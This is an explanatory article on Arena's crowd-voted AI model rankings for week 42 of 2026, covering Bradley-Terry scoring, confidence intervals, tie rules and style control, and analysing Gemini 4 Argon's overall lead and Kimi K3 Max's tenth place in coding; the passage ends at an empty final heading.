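# Arena's week 42 rankings, October 2026: Gemini 4 Argon first overall, Kimi K3 Max tenth in coding

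## How Arena turns blind votes into rankings

Arena is a company and website (arena.ai) that ranks AI models by the blind votes of its visitors. A visitor types a question, reads answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. Arena turns millions of these choices into a score for each model. In the rankings for 12 to 18 October 2026, the 42nd week of the year, Google's gemini-4-argon-high was first overall with 1525 points and Anthropic's claude-opus-5.5-high was second with 1507. In the ranking for programming questions, kimi-k3-max, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was tenth. The "high" and "max" settings set how much a model may reason before it answers. These figures come from the week 42 table by the Chinese technology news site IT Home (IT之家), which the portal NetEase (网易) also ran in *国产模型多领域站稳中上游* (2026).

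### Origins and name

The site opened as Chatbot Arena on 24 April 2023, according to Wikipedia's *Arena (AI platform)*. It was a side project of LMSYS, a research collective with roots at the University of California, Berkeley. Nine days later, Zheng, Sheng and colleagues (2023) published the first ranking in the launch post, *Chatbot Arena*, based on one week of votes. In *LMArena*, a company profile, Zhang (2026) credits the doctoral students Anastasios Angelopoulos and Wei-Lin Chiang, working with the professor Ion Stoica, with starting the site, but Angelopoulos is not among the launch post's six authors.

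The project moved to its own site, lmarena.ai, in September 2024. LMSYS's *Announcing a New Site for Chatbot Arena* (2024) explains the move. The project became a company in April 2025. On 28 January 2026 it dropped the "LM" (for language model) from its name, saying the platform had outgrown it. By then people were also voting on images and video. In June 2026 Arena reported more than 10 million monthly users and 82 million votes. It makes its money by selling evaluations to businesses and AI developers, so some of the firms it ranks may also be its customers.

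### One battle

In an Arena battle, a visitor enters a prompt, such as a request for a cake recipe without eggs, and sees answers from two unnamed models side by side. The visitor can ask the same two models follow-up questions before voting. After the vote, Arena reveals the models' names and draws new models for the next prompt, according to its *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode* (2026). The official rankings count only votes cast before the names are revealed, according to Arena's *FAQ*, and exclude votes from the mode in which visitors choose the two models.

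Publicly available models typically have equal chances of being drawn for a battle, but Arena may show new or leading ones more often, according to its policy of 30 April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026). At least one model in every battle must be publicly available; the other may be an unreleased model under a code name. Since March 2026, Arena has converted a tenth of ordinary one-model chats into battles, and it began counting votes from those battles on 12 May, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026).

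Arena excludes some votes before calculating the rankings. It keeps only a sample of the battles that start from very common prompts. When it tightened this filter in July 2025, the filter removed about 10% of all votes. Arena also drops conversations in which the visitor tries to make a model reveal its identity, which made up fewer than 4% of votes at that time. Since September 2025, it has also excluded voters whose pattern of choices looks statistically abnormal.

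### From votes to scores

A simple league table of wins would be unfair, because a model that happened to meet weak opponents would look strong. Arena instead uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method for paired comparisons. It assigns every AI model one number, the Arena score, and assumes that the chance of a win depends only on the difference between two scores. If $d$ is A's score minus B's, then

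$$P(\text{A beats B}) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}}$$

With equal scores, the chance is 50%. A lead of 10 points raises it to 51%, 50 points to 57% and 150 points to 70%. A lead that looks large in a table can therefore make very little difference in any one battle, since a model with a 50-point lead still loses 43 times in 100. The number 400 is a convention borrowed from chess, and a different number would stretch or shrink the scale without changing the order of the models.

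The scores come from a fit to all the votes at once. Suppose each pair of three invented models, A, B and C, meets in 100 battles. A beats B 60 times, B beats C 60 times, and A beats C 60 times. No set of scores can reproduce these results exactly. A 60% win rate corresponds to a 70-point lead, so if A leads B by 70 and B leads C by 70, A should lead C by 140 and win about 69 of their battles, not 60. The fit finds the scores that make the actual votes as probable as possible. In the Bradley-Terry model, these are the scores at which each model's expected number of wins equals its actual number. In this example, A scores 1047, B 1000 and C 953.

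| Pair | Actual result | Prediction from the fitted scores |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 60 wins for A | 57 |
| B against C | 60 wins for B | 57 |
| A against C | 60 wins for A | 63 |

A's expected wins, 57 plus 63, add up to the 120 it actually had. B's add up to 100 and C's to 80, which also match their actual wins. If A had beaten C 69 times, its lead over B would have been 70 points. With 60 wins over C, the lead is 47, even though the results between A and B are the same. Every score on Arena depends in this way on battles the model wasn't in.

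Newspapers understandably call the result an Elo score, after the chess rating. The first ranking, in 2023, used Elo, and a January 2026 help text from LMArena still described Elo updates, months after Bradley-Terry first appeared in the changelog. Elo and Bradley-Terry use the same formula for the chance of a win. However, Elo adjusts two ratings after each game by a step whose size someone has to choose, so the step size and the order of the games both affect the outcome. A study described in Michigan Engineering's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* (2025) found that Elo rankings of AI models depended heavily on such settings. Bradley-Terry has no such settings, and the study suggests it could be the best choice for large datasets in which each model has the same number of comparisons.

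Arena's data do not meet that last condition. In the overall ranking for week 42, one model has 84,095 votes and another has 4,069. To correct for such imbalances, Arena has since July 2025 given less weight to battles that appear more often. Its policy states that this keeps the scores unbiased whatever odds Arena uses to pick models for battles. The weighting makes the error margins somewhat wider.

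### Error margins

The figure after the ± sign marks a 95% confidence interval. Roughly, if Arena collected its votes afresh many times, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the model's true score. LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, the announcement of the company's open ranking code, includes a small example on released data in which one model has a rating of 1124.07 and a variance of 10.85. The standard error is the square root of the variance, 3.29, and multiplying it by 1.96 gives a margin of ±6.46. Before July 2025, Arena calculated its intervals by redrawing the votes at random many times and refitting the scores each time. It now uses a formula, after checking that the two methods agree closely.

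Margins shrink with the square root of the number of votes, so halving one takes about four times as many. A rough calculation shows the size to expect. Over $n$ battles against evenly matched opponents, a model's share of wins has a standard error of $0.5/\sqrt{n}$. Near an even match one point of score is worth about 0.144 percentage points of win share, so the standard error is about $347/\sqrt{n}$ points and the 95% margin about $680/\sqrt{n}$. The margins in the week 42 table follow this fairly well:

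| Model | Ranking | Votes | 680/√votes | Published margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-6.1-sol-max | coding | 911 | ±23 | ±20 |
| mimo-v2.6-pro | overall | 4,069 | ±11 | ±9 |
| claude-fable-5.1-max | overall | 13,063 | ±6 | ±6 |
| claude-fable-5-high | overall | 40,026 | ±3 | ±4 |
| claude-opus-4-6 | overall | 84,095 | ±2 | ±3 |

For the models with the most votes, the published margin is a little wider than the rough margin, as expected given the reweighting and the uncertainty in opponents' scores. Arena lists a model only after it has received at least 1,000 votes, when the margin is still around 20 points.

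All this accounts only for chance in which visitors voted, what they asked, and which models they got. If voters as a group favor a certain kind of answer, collecting more votes will measure that bias more precisely but won't remove it.

### Ranks and ties

Arena gives every model a rank of its own, in order of score, even when two scores are practically equal. Beside it stands a rank spread, the range of places the model could hold given everybody's error margins. In the announcement of the rule, Arena defines the two ends of the spread like this:

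- best rank = 1 + the number of models whose interval lies entirely above this model's interval;
- worst rank = 1 + the number of other models whose interval reaches above the bottom of this model's interval.

The announcement has no date, but Arena (2026) listed the rank spread in a guide to the columns on 17 March 2026, and the rankings still included it in November. For example, in Arena's overall ranking from mid-November, the first four models scored 1526 ±10, 1522 ±5, 1511 ±6 and 1507 ±6. The leader's interval runs from 1516 to 1536. The second and third models' intervals extend up to 1527 and 1517, both above 1516, while the fourth's ends at 1513. Two models could therefore be ahead of the leader, so the leader's spread is 1 to 3. The top two models' intervals are entirely above the fourth model's, so the fourth model's best rank is 3, and its full spread is 3 to 10.

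Arena says that "two models are tied if their rank spreads overlap". Taken literally, this would make the leader (1 to 3) and the fourth model (3 to 10) tied, because both spreads include rank 3, even though their intervals do not overlap. This definition is very generous because it includes every pair of models whose intervals overlap and some pairs whose intervals do not.

Under the older, stricter rule, a model counted as better than another only if the bottom of its interval lay above the top of the other's. Models that could not be separated from those above them shared a rank. In Cherry Studio's *Model Leaderboard* (2025), an automated copy of the ranking of 12 June 2025, four models with scores from 1417 to 1425 all stand third. The shared rank was the same number as the best rank in today's spread. Checking whether two intervals overlap is still the easiest comparison to make by eye.

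It is also more cautious than it needs to be. The interval test asks for a gap larger than the two margins added together, which amounts to supposing that one score is as much too high as it plausibly could be while the other is as much too low. Both at once is unlikely. The difference test puts the question directly, whether the gap itself could be zero, and the margin of a gap is smaller than the sum:

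$$m_{\text{gap}} \approx \sqrt{m_A^2 + m_B^2}$$

The two tests give different results for the second and third models in the November ranking, which are 11 points apart. Their margins, 5 and 6, also add up to 11, so their intervals meet at 1517 and the interval test cannot separate them. But the margin of the gap is only √(25 + 36), or 7.8 points, so the second model is ahead by the difference test. When two models have equal margins, the interval test requires a gap of twice the margin, while the difference test requires about 1.4 times the margin. Passing the interval test then corresponds to roughly 99.4% confidence instead of 95%.

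The square-root formula is an approximation because it treats the two scores as independent, although both come from the same fit. The difference test is the better guide for a single pair chosen in advance, but the stricter interval test gives some protection to someone scanning a long table for anything that stands out. Arena (2026) listed 427 models in its text ranking on 22 November, which makes about 91,000 possible pairs, and a 95% test will show a difference in about one in twenty pairs of truly equal models.

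### Style control

Voters may prefer an answer because it is longer or has more headings and lists, whatever it contains. Style control is Arena's correction for this, and it works inside the fit. Each battle gets an extra term $s$, the advantage in points that A's answer has from its style:

$$P(\text{A beats B}) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(d+s)/400}}$$

The size of $s$ depends on how much the two answers differ in the measured features, such as length, and on how much each feature sways voters. The fit estimates each feature's influence from the votes, together with the scores. Suppose A beats B in 57 of 100 battles, a lead of 50 points, and A's answers are usually longer. If the fit estimates from all the votes that the extra length adds 20 points, A's style-controlled lead is 30 points, and the model predicts 54 wins in 100 when the answers are alike in style. The fit can separate the effect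 of style from A's underlying strength because style varies from battle to battle. A sometimes gives the shorter answer, and its results in those battles are evidence of how well it does without the extra length.

The style correction covers only features that Arena measures, and it assumes that a given difference in style affects votes about equally whichever model produces it. It also does not separate padding from thoroughness, so if a longer answer is better because it covers more, the correction removes some of the credit the model earned.

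Arena uses the same method to correct for other distortions. When it began to count battles from converted chats, it found that voters there favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the model they had just been talking to, so it added a term for each bias. But in August 2025 it switched the default to the plain fit for its ranking of models that search the web, because style affected votes differently there.

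### The separate rankings

Arena runs many rankings and fits each one separately. The overall ranking uses all text conversations. The coding ranking uses only those about programming, and similar subsets exist for mathematics, hard prompts, expert questions and a number of occupations. In the front-end ranking, which Arena calls Code Arena: WebDev, models build working web pages and apps, and people try them out before voting. The "Code" tab on Arena's site leads to this front-end ranking, while the coding ranking is a filter within text. Other rankings cover full-stack apps, web pages built from an image, image understanding, documents, web search, and making and editing images and video. The agent ranking, live since 4 June 2026, scores how models behave in sessions with tools and does not use battles. According to Arena's notes on its public dataset of past rankings, style control exists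 for text, images, search and documents, but not for the front-end ranking.

Scores from different rankings cannot be compared, because the Bradley-Terry formula uses only the differences between scores within a ranking. Adding 100 points to every model would change no prediction, so the level of the scale is a matter of convention. In the week 42 table, claude-opus-5.5-high has 1507 points overall and 1550 in coding, and the same model with the "max" setting has 1813 in the front-end ranking. These scores don't show that the model is better at web pages than at conversation, though its position in each ranking can be compared with some care.

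Even the gaps between scores cannot be compared across rankings. Arena also offers a version of the overall ranking that leaves out ties, and the two versions from mid-November show the effect on nearly the same data. Leaving out ties removed a little under a quarter of the leader's votes, raised its score from 1526 to 1550, and widened its lead over one of Google's cheaper models from 29 points to 36, though the models themselves had not changed. Ties pull win rates towards an even split, so every gap looks larger without them.

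### Who compiles the weekly table

The scores in the week 42 rankings are Arena's, but the weekly edition, the selection of rows and the commentary are IT Home's. IT Home has run the numbered weekly series since at least July 2026, when IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026) appeared as number "2026-29", for 13 to 19 July. It had much the same format, including the added rows for Chinese models outside the top ten. Arena's changelog is organized by day and mentions no weekly edition, its ranking pages carry the date of a single day, and its archive files past rankings by publication date. IT Home nevertheless wrote that Arena had "released" the week 42 rankings, and others repeated the claim. For example, 杨 (2026), *Arena 公布 2026 年第 42 周 AI 大模型周榜*, a reprint on the site DoNews, credits Arena with a weekly list in its headline.

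IT Home's copy of the ranking for week 47, 16 to 22 November, can be checked against Arena's page of 22 November. Both give Google's two leading models 1527 and 1520 points. Further down, some scores differ by a point and two models swap places. Meta's Muse Wonder has 1511 points and is fourth in one list, while in the other it has 1512 points and is just behind a version of Gemini 4 Neon. The model claude-fable-5.2 is seventh with 1503 points at IT Home and eighth with 1502 at Arena. Small differences like these would be expected if the two copies were made at slightly different times, because the ranking keeps changing.

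Each weekly ranking draws on accumulated votes, not just that week's. For example, claude-opus-4-6 had 64,747 votes in the July edition and 84,095 thirteen weeks later, an average of about 1,500 new votes a week. For an old model like this, a single week adds less than 2% to its votes, so its score can hardly move. A new model's score can move more because a week may bring a large share of all its votes.

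IT Home's remarks about ties should be read with more caution than its figures. It correctly states in its standing note that gaps within the error range count as ties and that scores from different rankings should not be compared. But in the edition for 6 to 12 July, it called the first five models tied because they lay within 30 points of each other. The second model had 1504 ±4 and the fifth 1494 ±4. Those intervals do not overlap, so the two models are not tied even under the more cautious of the two tests.

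## The overall ranking: Gemini 4 Argon first, Claude Opus 5.5 second

Google's gemini-4-argon-high led the overall ranking in week 42 by 18 points, and the next nine models had scores close to one another. These are the first ten rows in NetEase's copy of the week 42 table. Prices are in US dollars per million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), with input first and output second.

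| Place | Model | Company | Score | Votes | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | gemini-4-argon-high | Google | 1525 ±9 | 4,892 | $2 / $10 |
| 2 | claude-opus-5.5-high | Anthropic | 1507 ±8 | 6,272 | $4 / $20 |
| 3 | claude-opus-4-6-high | Anthropic | 1504 ±3 | 79,415 | $5 / $25 |
| 4 | claude-fable-5-high | Anthropic | 1504 ±4 | 40,026 | $10 / $50 |
| 5 | claude-opus-4-7-high | Anthropic | 1501 ±4 | 65,192 | $5 / $25 |
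| 6 | claude-fable-5.1-max | Anthropic | 1501 ±6 | 13,063 | $10 / $50 |
| 7 | claude-opus-4-6 | Anthropic | 1498 ±3 | 84,095 | $5 / $25 |
| 8 | gemini-3.8-flash-high | Google | 1497 ±5 | 31,437 | $0.75 / $3.75 |
| 9 | muse-spark-1.3-max | Meta | 1494 ±6 | 14,694 | $1.25 / $4.25 |
| 10 | claude-opus-4-7 | Anthropic | 1494 ±4 | 66,315 | $5 / $25 |

Argon leads second place by more than the 13 points that separate second from tenth. Anthropic has seven of the top ten places, Google two, Meta one and OpenAI none. Price is a poor guide to rank. Claude Fable 5 costs more than 13 times as much per token as Gemini 3.8 Flash, the cheapest of the ten. Flash is 7 points behind it and should win about 49 of every 100 battles between them.

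The top two models also have the fewest votes. This makes their positions somewhat suspect, because scores based on few votes vary more and so appear more often at the extremes of a ranking.

### The two models

Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September 2026. *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) describes it as a model for coding, business knowledge work and defense against cyberattacks, and says it would be "rolling out soon". *Google's first Gemini 4 model is 'Argon'* (Moon, 2026) adds that Google also trained it for creative writing, which probably matters more than cyber defense in a ranking based on everyday conversations.

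Arena added Argon to its text ranking on the day of the announcement. At that point, Schenck (2026) reported in *Google pulls back the curtain to tease Gemini 4 Argon*, Google was still testing the model with limited groups, so most people could try it only in an Arena battle. Google made it generally available on 13 October, the second day of week 42, when Kavukcuoglu (2026) offered it to developers, businesses, scientists and consumers in a second post titled *Gemini 4 Argon*. Slashdot's *Google Launches Flagship AI Model Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) quotes a Reuters report that the release followed months of delays.

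The table shows Argon's introductory price of $2 and $10, which Google set until 30 November, with $4 and $20 to follow, according to *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon, a Frontier AI Model* (2026), a Newsroom America summary of Google's post. At the full price, Argon costs the same per token as Opus 5.5. The cost of a task also depends on how many tokens a model uses, and Argon used fewer. On Arena's page of 22 November, when the introductory price still applied, the median task cost $0.03 with Argon and $0.08 with Opus 5.5. At the full price, Argon's median would be about $0.06.

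Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and Arena added it to the text ranking three days later. *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (Anthropic, 2026) calls it the first model of a new Claude 5.5 family and says it matches Claude Fable 5.1 for most work and costs 40% less to run than its predecessor, Opus 5. Part of that saving comes from a 20% cut in the price per token. *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks* (Franzen, 2026) explains that the model also needs fewer tokens to finish a task.

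Arena's results fit Anthropic's comparison of Opus 5.5 with Fable 5.1. Opus 5.5 is 6 points ahead in the week 42 table, but the gap has a margin of 10 points, so the two are tied, and Opus 5.5 costs 60% less per token. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the technical report on the model, lists gains over Opus 5 in coding, mathematics, science and long professional tasks. Arena's voters also preferred Opus 5.5 to Opus 5 in ordinary conversation. Opus 5 scored 1493 ±5 in IT Home's edition for 31 August to 6 September, 14 points below Opus 5.5's October score. The two scores are six weeks apart, but the scale hardly shifted in that time, since the four rows for the older models Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 moved by at most a point.

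### Testing Argon's lead

With an 18-point lead, Argon should win about 52.6% of its battles with Opus 5.5. Nobody would notice this difference after using both models for a day. Distinguishing it from an even split would take about 1,400 votes if Arena counted only direct battles between the two. Arena can detect it sooner because it also uses each model's battles against other models.

Argon's interval runs from 1516 to 1534 and Opus 5.5's from 1499 to 1515, so they miss overlapping by one point. Since the published figures are whole numbers, the exact intervals might touch. The difference test is clearer. The 18-point gap has a margin of √(81 + 64), or about 12 points, which puts Argon's real lead between 6 and 30 points. That corresponds to a win rate between 50.9% and 54.3%.

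IT Home nevertheless applied its 30-point rule again and described the leading models as close to tied. A 30-point cutoff would be about right for two newly listed models with margins of ±21 each. The cutoff is 12 points for Argon and Opus 5.5, and about 4 for the two versions of Opus 4.6, which have margins of ±3.

The test is probably slightly too strict here because the two scores are not fully independent. If Arena's score for a common opponent is too high, the scores of both Argon and Opus 5.5 are too high as well, and the error largely cancels in the gap between them. A margin that ignored repeat voting would err in the other direction, by being too narrow. One visitor can cast many votes, and people's preferences are fairly consistent, so 5,000 votes from a few hundred enthusiasts would carry less information than 5,000 from 5,000 people.

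Luck is a more serious worry. The model at the top of a long ranking has probably had some good luck as well as real strength, because an equally strong model with bad luck would be less likely to get there. How much to discount the score depends on how much models really differ. Suppose, as a guess, that the true scores of new models from the leading companies are scattered around 1500 with a standard deviation of 10 points. Argon's margin of ±9 corresponds to a standard error of 4.6 points, so the best estimate of its true score is

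$$1500 + \frac{10^2}{10^2 + 4.6^2} \times (1525 - 1500) \approx 1521$$

The same calculation takes Opus 5.5 from 1507 to 1506, and the expected lead falls from 18 points to about 15.

The votes since then provide a better check than any guess about the spread. By week 47, 16 to 22 November, Argon had more than five times as many votes as in week 42 and Opus 5.5 nearly three times as many, according to IT Home. If a score is roughly an average over a model's votes, the two editions together show what the new votes alone would have given:

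| Model | Week 42 | Week 47 | New votes | Score from new votes alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argon | 1525 ±9 | 1520 ±5 | 22,301 | about 1519 |
| Opus 5.5 | 1507 ±8 | 1506 ±6 | 12,014 | about 1505 |

The October ranking that put Argon first did not include the new votes, so any luck Argon had then cannot inflate its lead in them. On these votes alone, Argon still leads Opus 5.5 by about 13 points, plus or minus about 8. Argon was therefore ahead in October, though probably by a little less than the week 42 table suggests, and 52% is a fair estimate of its win rate against Opus 5.5.

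All of these new votes also came after the general release, whereas many of the first 4,892 came before it. The scores from the two periods, 1525 and about 1519, are within each other's margins of error, so there is no sign that people voting before the release judged a noticeably better model than the one Google released.

### Second to tenth place

Opus 5.5's second place is much less secure than Gemini 4 Argon's first. It leads claude-opus-4-6-high by 3 points, with a margin of error of more than 8. Based on the votes alone, the odds that it is the stronger of the two are about three to one. Under Arena's rule for rank spreads, it could place anywhere from 2nd to at least 9th. In another snapshot of Arena's ranking, Meta's Muse Wonder is second, but the week 42 table doesn't include that model.

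The two tests from the previous section give these results for the nine models behind Argon:

| Place | Model | Ahead of, by the difference test | Ahead of, by the interval test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | claude-opus-5.5-high | 7th to 10th | 10th |
| 3 | claude-opus-4-6-high | 7th to 10th | 9th and 10th |
| 4 | claude-fable-5-high | 7th to 10th | 10th |
| 5 | claude-opus-4-7-high | 10th | none |
| 6 to 9 | the other four | none | none |

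Neither test separates any of these models from its immediate neighbor. Of the 36 pairs among the nine models, the difference test separates 13 and the interval test only four. Even if all nine were equally good, the difference test would separate about two pairs by chance, so the narrowest results deserve little confidence. One of them is Opus 5.5's 9-point lead over claude-opus-4-6, just above the margin of 8.5. The table supports little more than the conclusion that the models in second, third and fourth place are, as a group, slightly better liked than those in seventh to tenth. The fifth and sixth could belong with either group.

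More votes won't separate the closest pairs any time soon. By the rough formula for margins, two models 3 points apart would each need about 100,000 votes, and none of the ten has that many. Opus 5.5 had almost three times as many votes in week 47 as in week 42 but was still tied with Fable 5 and Opus 4.6.

The older models' scores also come from a somewhat different mix of questions. When Arena began counting votes from converted chats in May, it noted that these chats lean towards longer and harder prompts, coding and instruction following, and that it uses no ties from them. All the votes for Argon and Opus 5.5 were cast after that change, while Opus 4.6 and 4.7 received some of theirs before it. Arena still scores all the models on one scale. The effect may well be small, but the gaps between these models are small too, and the change affects the comparison between Argon and Opus 5.5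 less than a comparison of either with Opus 4.6.

### Several rows for one model

Six of the ten rows belong to four Anthropic models older than Opus 5.5, because Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 each appear twice, once with the suffix "high" and once without. In IT Home's edition for 6 to 12 July, the corresponding names ended in "thinking" instead of "high", so the rows without a suffix presumably show the same models answering without extended reasoning.

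Reasoning adds 6 points to Opus 4.6's score and 7 points to Opus 4.7's. Both gaps exceed their margins, which are 4.2 and 5.7 points, so the benefit is probably real, but it is small. The version with reasoning would win about 51 battles in 100 against the version without it. Reasoning also adds little to the cost. On Arena's page of 22 November, the median task cost $0.07 with reasoning and $0.06 without it for Opus 4.6, and $0.06 either way for Opus 4.7.

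Separate rows help anyone choosing a setting, but they also make a model's place depend partly on how many versions of its rivals Arena lists. If Arena listed each model once, the plain versions of Opus 4.6 and 4.7 would disappear. Gemini 3.8 Flash would move from eighth to seventh and Muse Spark 1.3 from ninth to eighth, and two models from below tenth place would enter the list. If Arena listed each company once, only three of the ten rows would remain. The scores would stay the same in both cases, which is one reason to trust them more than the places.

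More rows also give a company more chances of a lucky score. If two equally good versions each have a margin of ±9, the higher score will on average be about 2.6 points above their true strength. The effect is small for the six older Anthropic rows, since five of them have margins of only 3 or 4 points.

Anthropic's older models fill so much of the top ten partly because several newer ones scored lower. Opus 4.7 isn't measurably ahead of Opus 4.6. Opus 4.8, which Arena added in June, had 1482 points in mid-November and stood 27th, according to IT Home, while claude-opus-4-6-high had 1503. Opus 5, added in July, was ninth in early September and had left the top ten by week 42. Anthropic's seven rows therefore reflect several well-liked models, but its scores haven't risen steadily from one release to the next. IT Home's November commentary also noted how many places the family occupied, and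 said Anthropic's five models in the top eight were within 6 points of one another.

### First place before and after week 42

Claude Fable 5 was first in IT Home's editions for 6 to 12 July and 31 August to 6 September. The table compares the top two models in five editions, with the gap between them in the last column.

| Dates | First | Second | Lead | Margin of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
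| 6 to 12 July | Claude Fable 5, 1505 ±8 | Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning, 1504 ±4 | 1 | 9 |
| 31 August to 6 September | Claude Fable 5, 1507 ±5 | Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning, 1505 ±4 | 2 | 6 |
| 12 to 18 October | Gemini 4 Argon, 1525 ±9 | Claude Opus 5.5, 1507 ±8 | 18 | 12 |
| 9 to 15 November | Gemini 4 Carbon, 1526 ±10 | Gemini 4 Argon, 1522 ±5 | 4 | 11 |
| 16 to 22 November | Gemini 4 Carbon, 1527 ±10 | Gemini 4 Argon, 1520 ±5 | 7 | 11 |

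The lead exceeds the margin only in October. Over the summer, Fable 5 was effectively tied with Opus 4.6, so either could have been first. The week 42 table shows Argon's rank unchanged from the week before, so it must have taken first place between 30 September, when Arena listed it, and 11 October. Fable 5's score went from 1507 to 1504, a change well within its margin, and Argon came in 21 points higher.

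The change in November is much less certain. Gemini 4 Carbon, another new Google model, entered the ranking in first place in week 46, 4 points ahead of Argon. IT Home called the two tied, this time correctly. A week later the lead had grown to 7 points, but Carbon's vote count had barely changed, going from 4,273 to 4,262. Arena seems to remove some votes after the fact, since the counts of several older models also dropped slightly that week. Argon gained more than 6,000 votes in the same week, and its score fell by 2 points, which accounts for most of the change in the gap.

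In November, Carbon had a very high score from fewer than 5,000 votes, much as Argon did in week 42. Argon lost 5 points as it received more votes. A similar loss would leave Carbon 2 points ahead of Argon, which would be a statistical tie.

In Arena's own ranking of 22 November, two other newcomers, Google's Gemini 4 Neon and Meta's Muse Wonder, followed Carbon and Argon. Opus 5.5 had dropped to fifth with 1507 points, the same score that had put it second in October.

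## Kimi K3 Max in the coding and front-end rankings

Kimi K3 Max was the top Chinese model in both the overall and coding rankings of week 42. It was 16th overall and tenth in coding, and the coding result made headlines in China. In the front-end ranking, which Kimi had led in July, it was 14th, behind two versions of Alibaba's Qwen 3.8.

### The model

Beijing-based Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* (2026). K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K3*, describes a mixture-of-experts design in which 92 of the 93 layers each contain 896 small networks, or "experts". For each token, the model selects 16 of them to work alongside two that are always active. It uses about 104 billion parameters, or 3.7% of the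 total, to process each token, so it needs much less computation than its size suggests, though the computers running it still have to store all 2.8 trillion.

Moonshot AI's launch post, *Kimi K3* (2026), describes two other changes. Kimi Delta Attention, used in 69 of the layers, is a more efficient way to relate each token to earlier ones. Attention Residuals let a layer draw selectively on the outputs of earlier layers, which most models just add together. Moonshot estimates that these changes and better training methods made K3 about 2.5 times as efficient to scale as its predecessor, Kimi K2. K3 accepts text and images, up to about a million tokens at once. At launch it always ran at its "max" reasoning setting, so the "kimi-k3" in the July rankings and the later "kimi-k3-max" are the same model.

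Moonshot published K3's weights on 27 July. They take up 1.56 terabytes (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*), and Moonshot recommends running them on 64 or more AI chips. Few people will run K3 at home, so in practice open weights mean that other companies can sell access to it. On the day of the release, seven providers were doing so through the marketplace OpenRouter. Most charged the same as Moonshot, $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens.

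The licence limits this business somewhat. A company that sells access to models needs a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially if it and its affiliates have combined revenue of more than $20 million in any 12 months. K2's licence only required very large users to display the model's name. Willison credits Moonshot with calling K3 "open weight" rather than "open source", a distinction that the Beijing government's page doesn't make. Moonshot also released parts of its infrastructure, including tools for running AI agents at scale, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026).

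In its launch post, Moonshot ranks K3 behind Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol overall and admits to "a noticeable gap in user experience" with both. Arena's voters more or less judge user experience, so Moonshot's own account suggests that K3 would place somewhat below the top of the overall ranking.

### The coding ranking

NetEase's copy of the week 42 table gives these scores for the first eleven models in the coding ranking and for the other Chinese models in the first thirty:

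| Place | Model | Company | Score | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | gemini-4-argon-high | Google | 1562 ±17 | 1,233 |
| 2 | claude-fable-5-high | Anthropic | 1551 ±7 | 10,404 |
| 3 | claude-opus-4-7-high | Anthropic | 1550 ±6 | 18,591 |
| 4 | claude-opus-4-6-high | Anthropic | 1550 ±6 | 20,617 |
| 5 | claude-opus-5.5-high | Anthropic | 1550 ±16 | 1,444 |
| 6 | claude-opus-4-6 | Anthropic | 1548 ±5 | 23,351 |
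| 7 | claude-opus-4-7 | Anthropic | 1546 ±6 | 18,816 |
| 8 | gpt-6.1-sol-max | OpenAI | 1545 ±20 | 911 |
| 9 | gpt-6-astra-max | OpenAI | 1542 ±12 | 2,424 |
| 10 | kimi-k3-max | Moonshot | 1540 ±7 | 7,775 |
| 11 | mimo-v2.6-pro | Xiaomi | 1539 ±18 | 1,107 |
| 26 | deepseek-v4.1-flash-max | DeepSeek | 1528 ±11 | 3,026 |
| 27 | glm-5.3-flash | Z.ai | 1525 ±8 | 7,267 |
| 28 | qwen3.7-max-preview | Alibaba | 1524 ±18 | 1,165 |
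| 29 | qwen3.8-max | Alibaba | 1524 ±8 | 7,077 |

Only 22 points separate first place from tenth. The coding ranking is also based on fewer votes, since about a quarter of Arena's text votes concern programming. Argon has 1,233 coding votes out of 4,892 total, and its margin of error is ±17 in coding, compared with ±9 overall.

Argon's lead is therefore much less secure here than in the overall ranking. It is 11 points ahead of Fable 5, but the margin of error on that gap is 18 points (√(17² + 7²)), so the two are statistically tied.

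### When Kimi entered the top ten

"Kimi K3 Max breaks into the coding top ten" is roughly how 杨 headlined the week 42 results on DoNews. The text underneath, which comes from IT Home, makes a different claim: that Kimi was *stable* in the top ten for the first time. The table marks Kimi's rank as unchanged from the week before. That mark isn't strong evidence by itself, because the table marks all fifteen of the coding models above as unchanged, which would be a very quiet week. Earlier editions settle the matter:

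| Dates | Place in coding | Score | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 to 19 July | 10 | 1529 ±22 | 798 |
| 20 to 26 July | 8 | 1530 | not reported |
| 27 July to 2 August | 8 | 1531 ±20 | 947 |
| 31 August to 6 September | 6 | 1542 ±9 | 4,719 |
| 12 to 18 October | 10 | 1540 ±7 | 7,775 |

Kimi entered the top ten in the week of its release, and IT Home reported it at the time. The DoNews headline came about three months later. The figures for the week after the release come from Daily News' *Kimi K3 Leads Front-End Development as Claude Dominates Arena AI Rankings* (2026), a news digest that appears to be automated, but they agree with the editions before and after. In the edition after that week's, IT Home called Kimi a new entry again, presumably because "max" had been added to its name.

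IT Home's use of "stable" is easier to defend. In July, Kimi's score came from fewer than 1,000 votes and had a margin of error of more than 20 points, so a place in the top ten could easily have been luck. By October the margin was 7 points. But the stability was not new either, because the margin was already down to 9 points in early September, when IT Home reported Kimi in sixth place.

Kimi fell from sixth in September to tenth in October because four newcomers ranked above it: Argon, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. The same five Claude models were ahead of it in both months, and its score changed by only 2 points.

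### Testing tenth place

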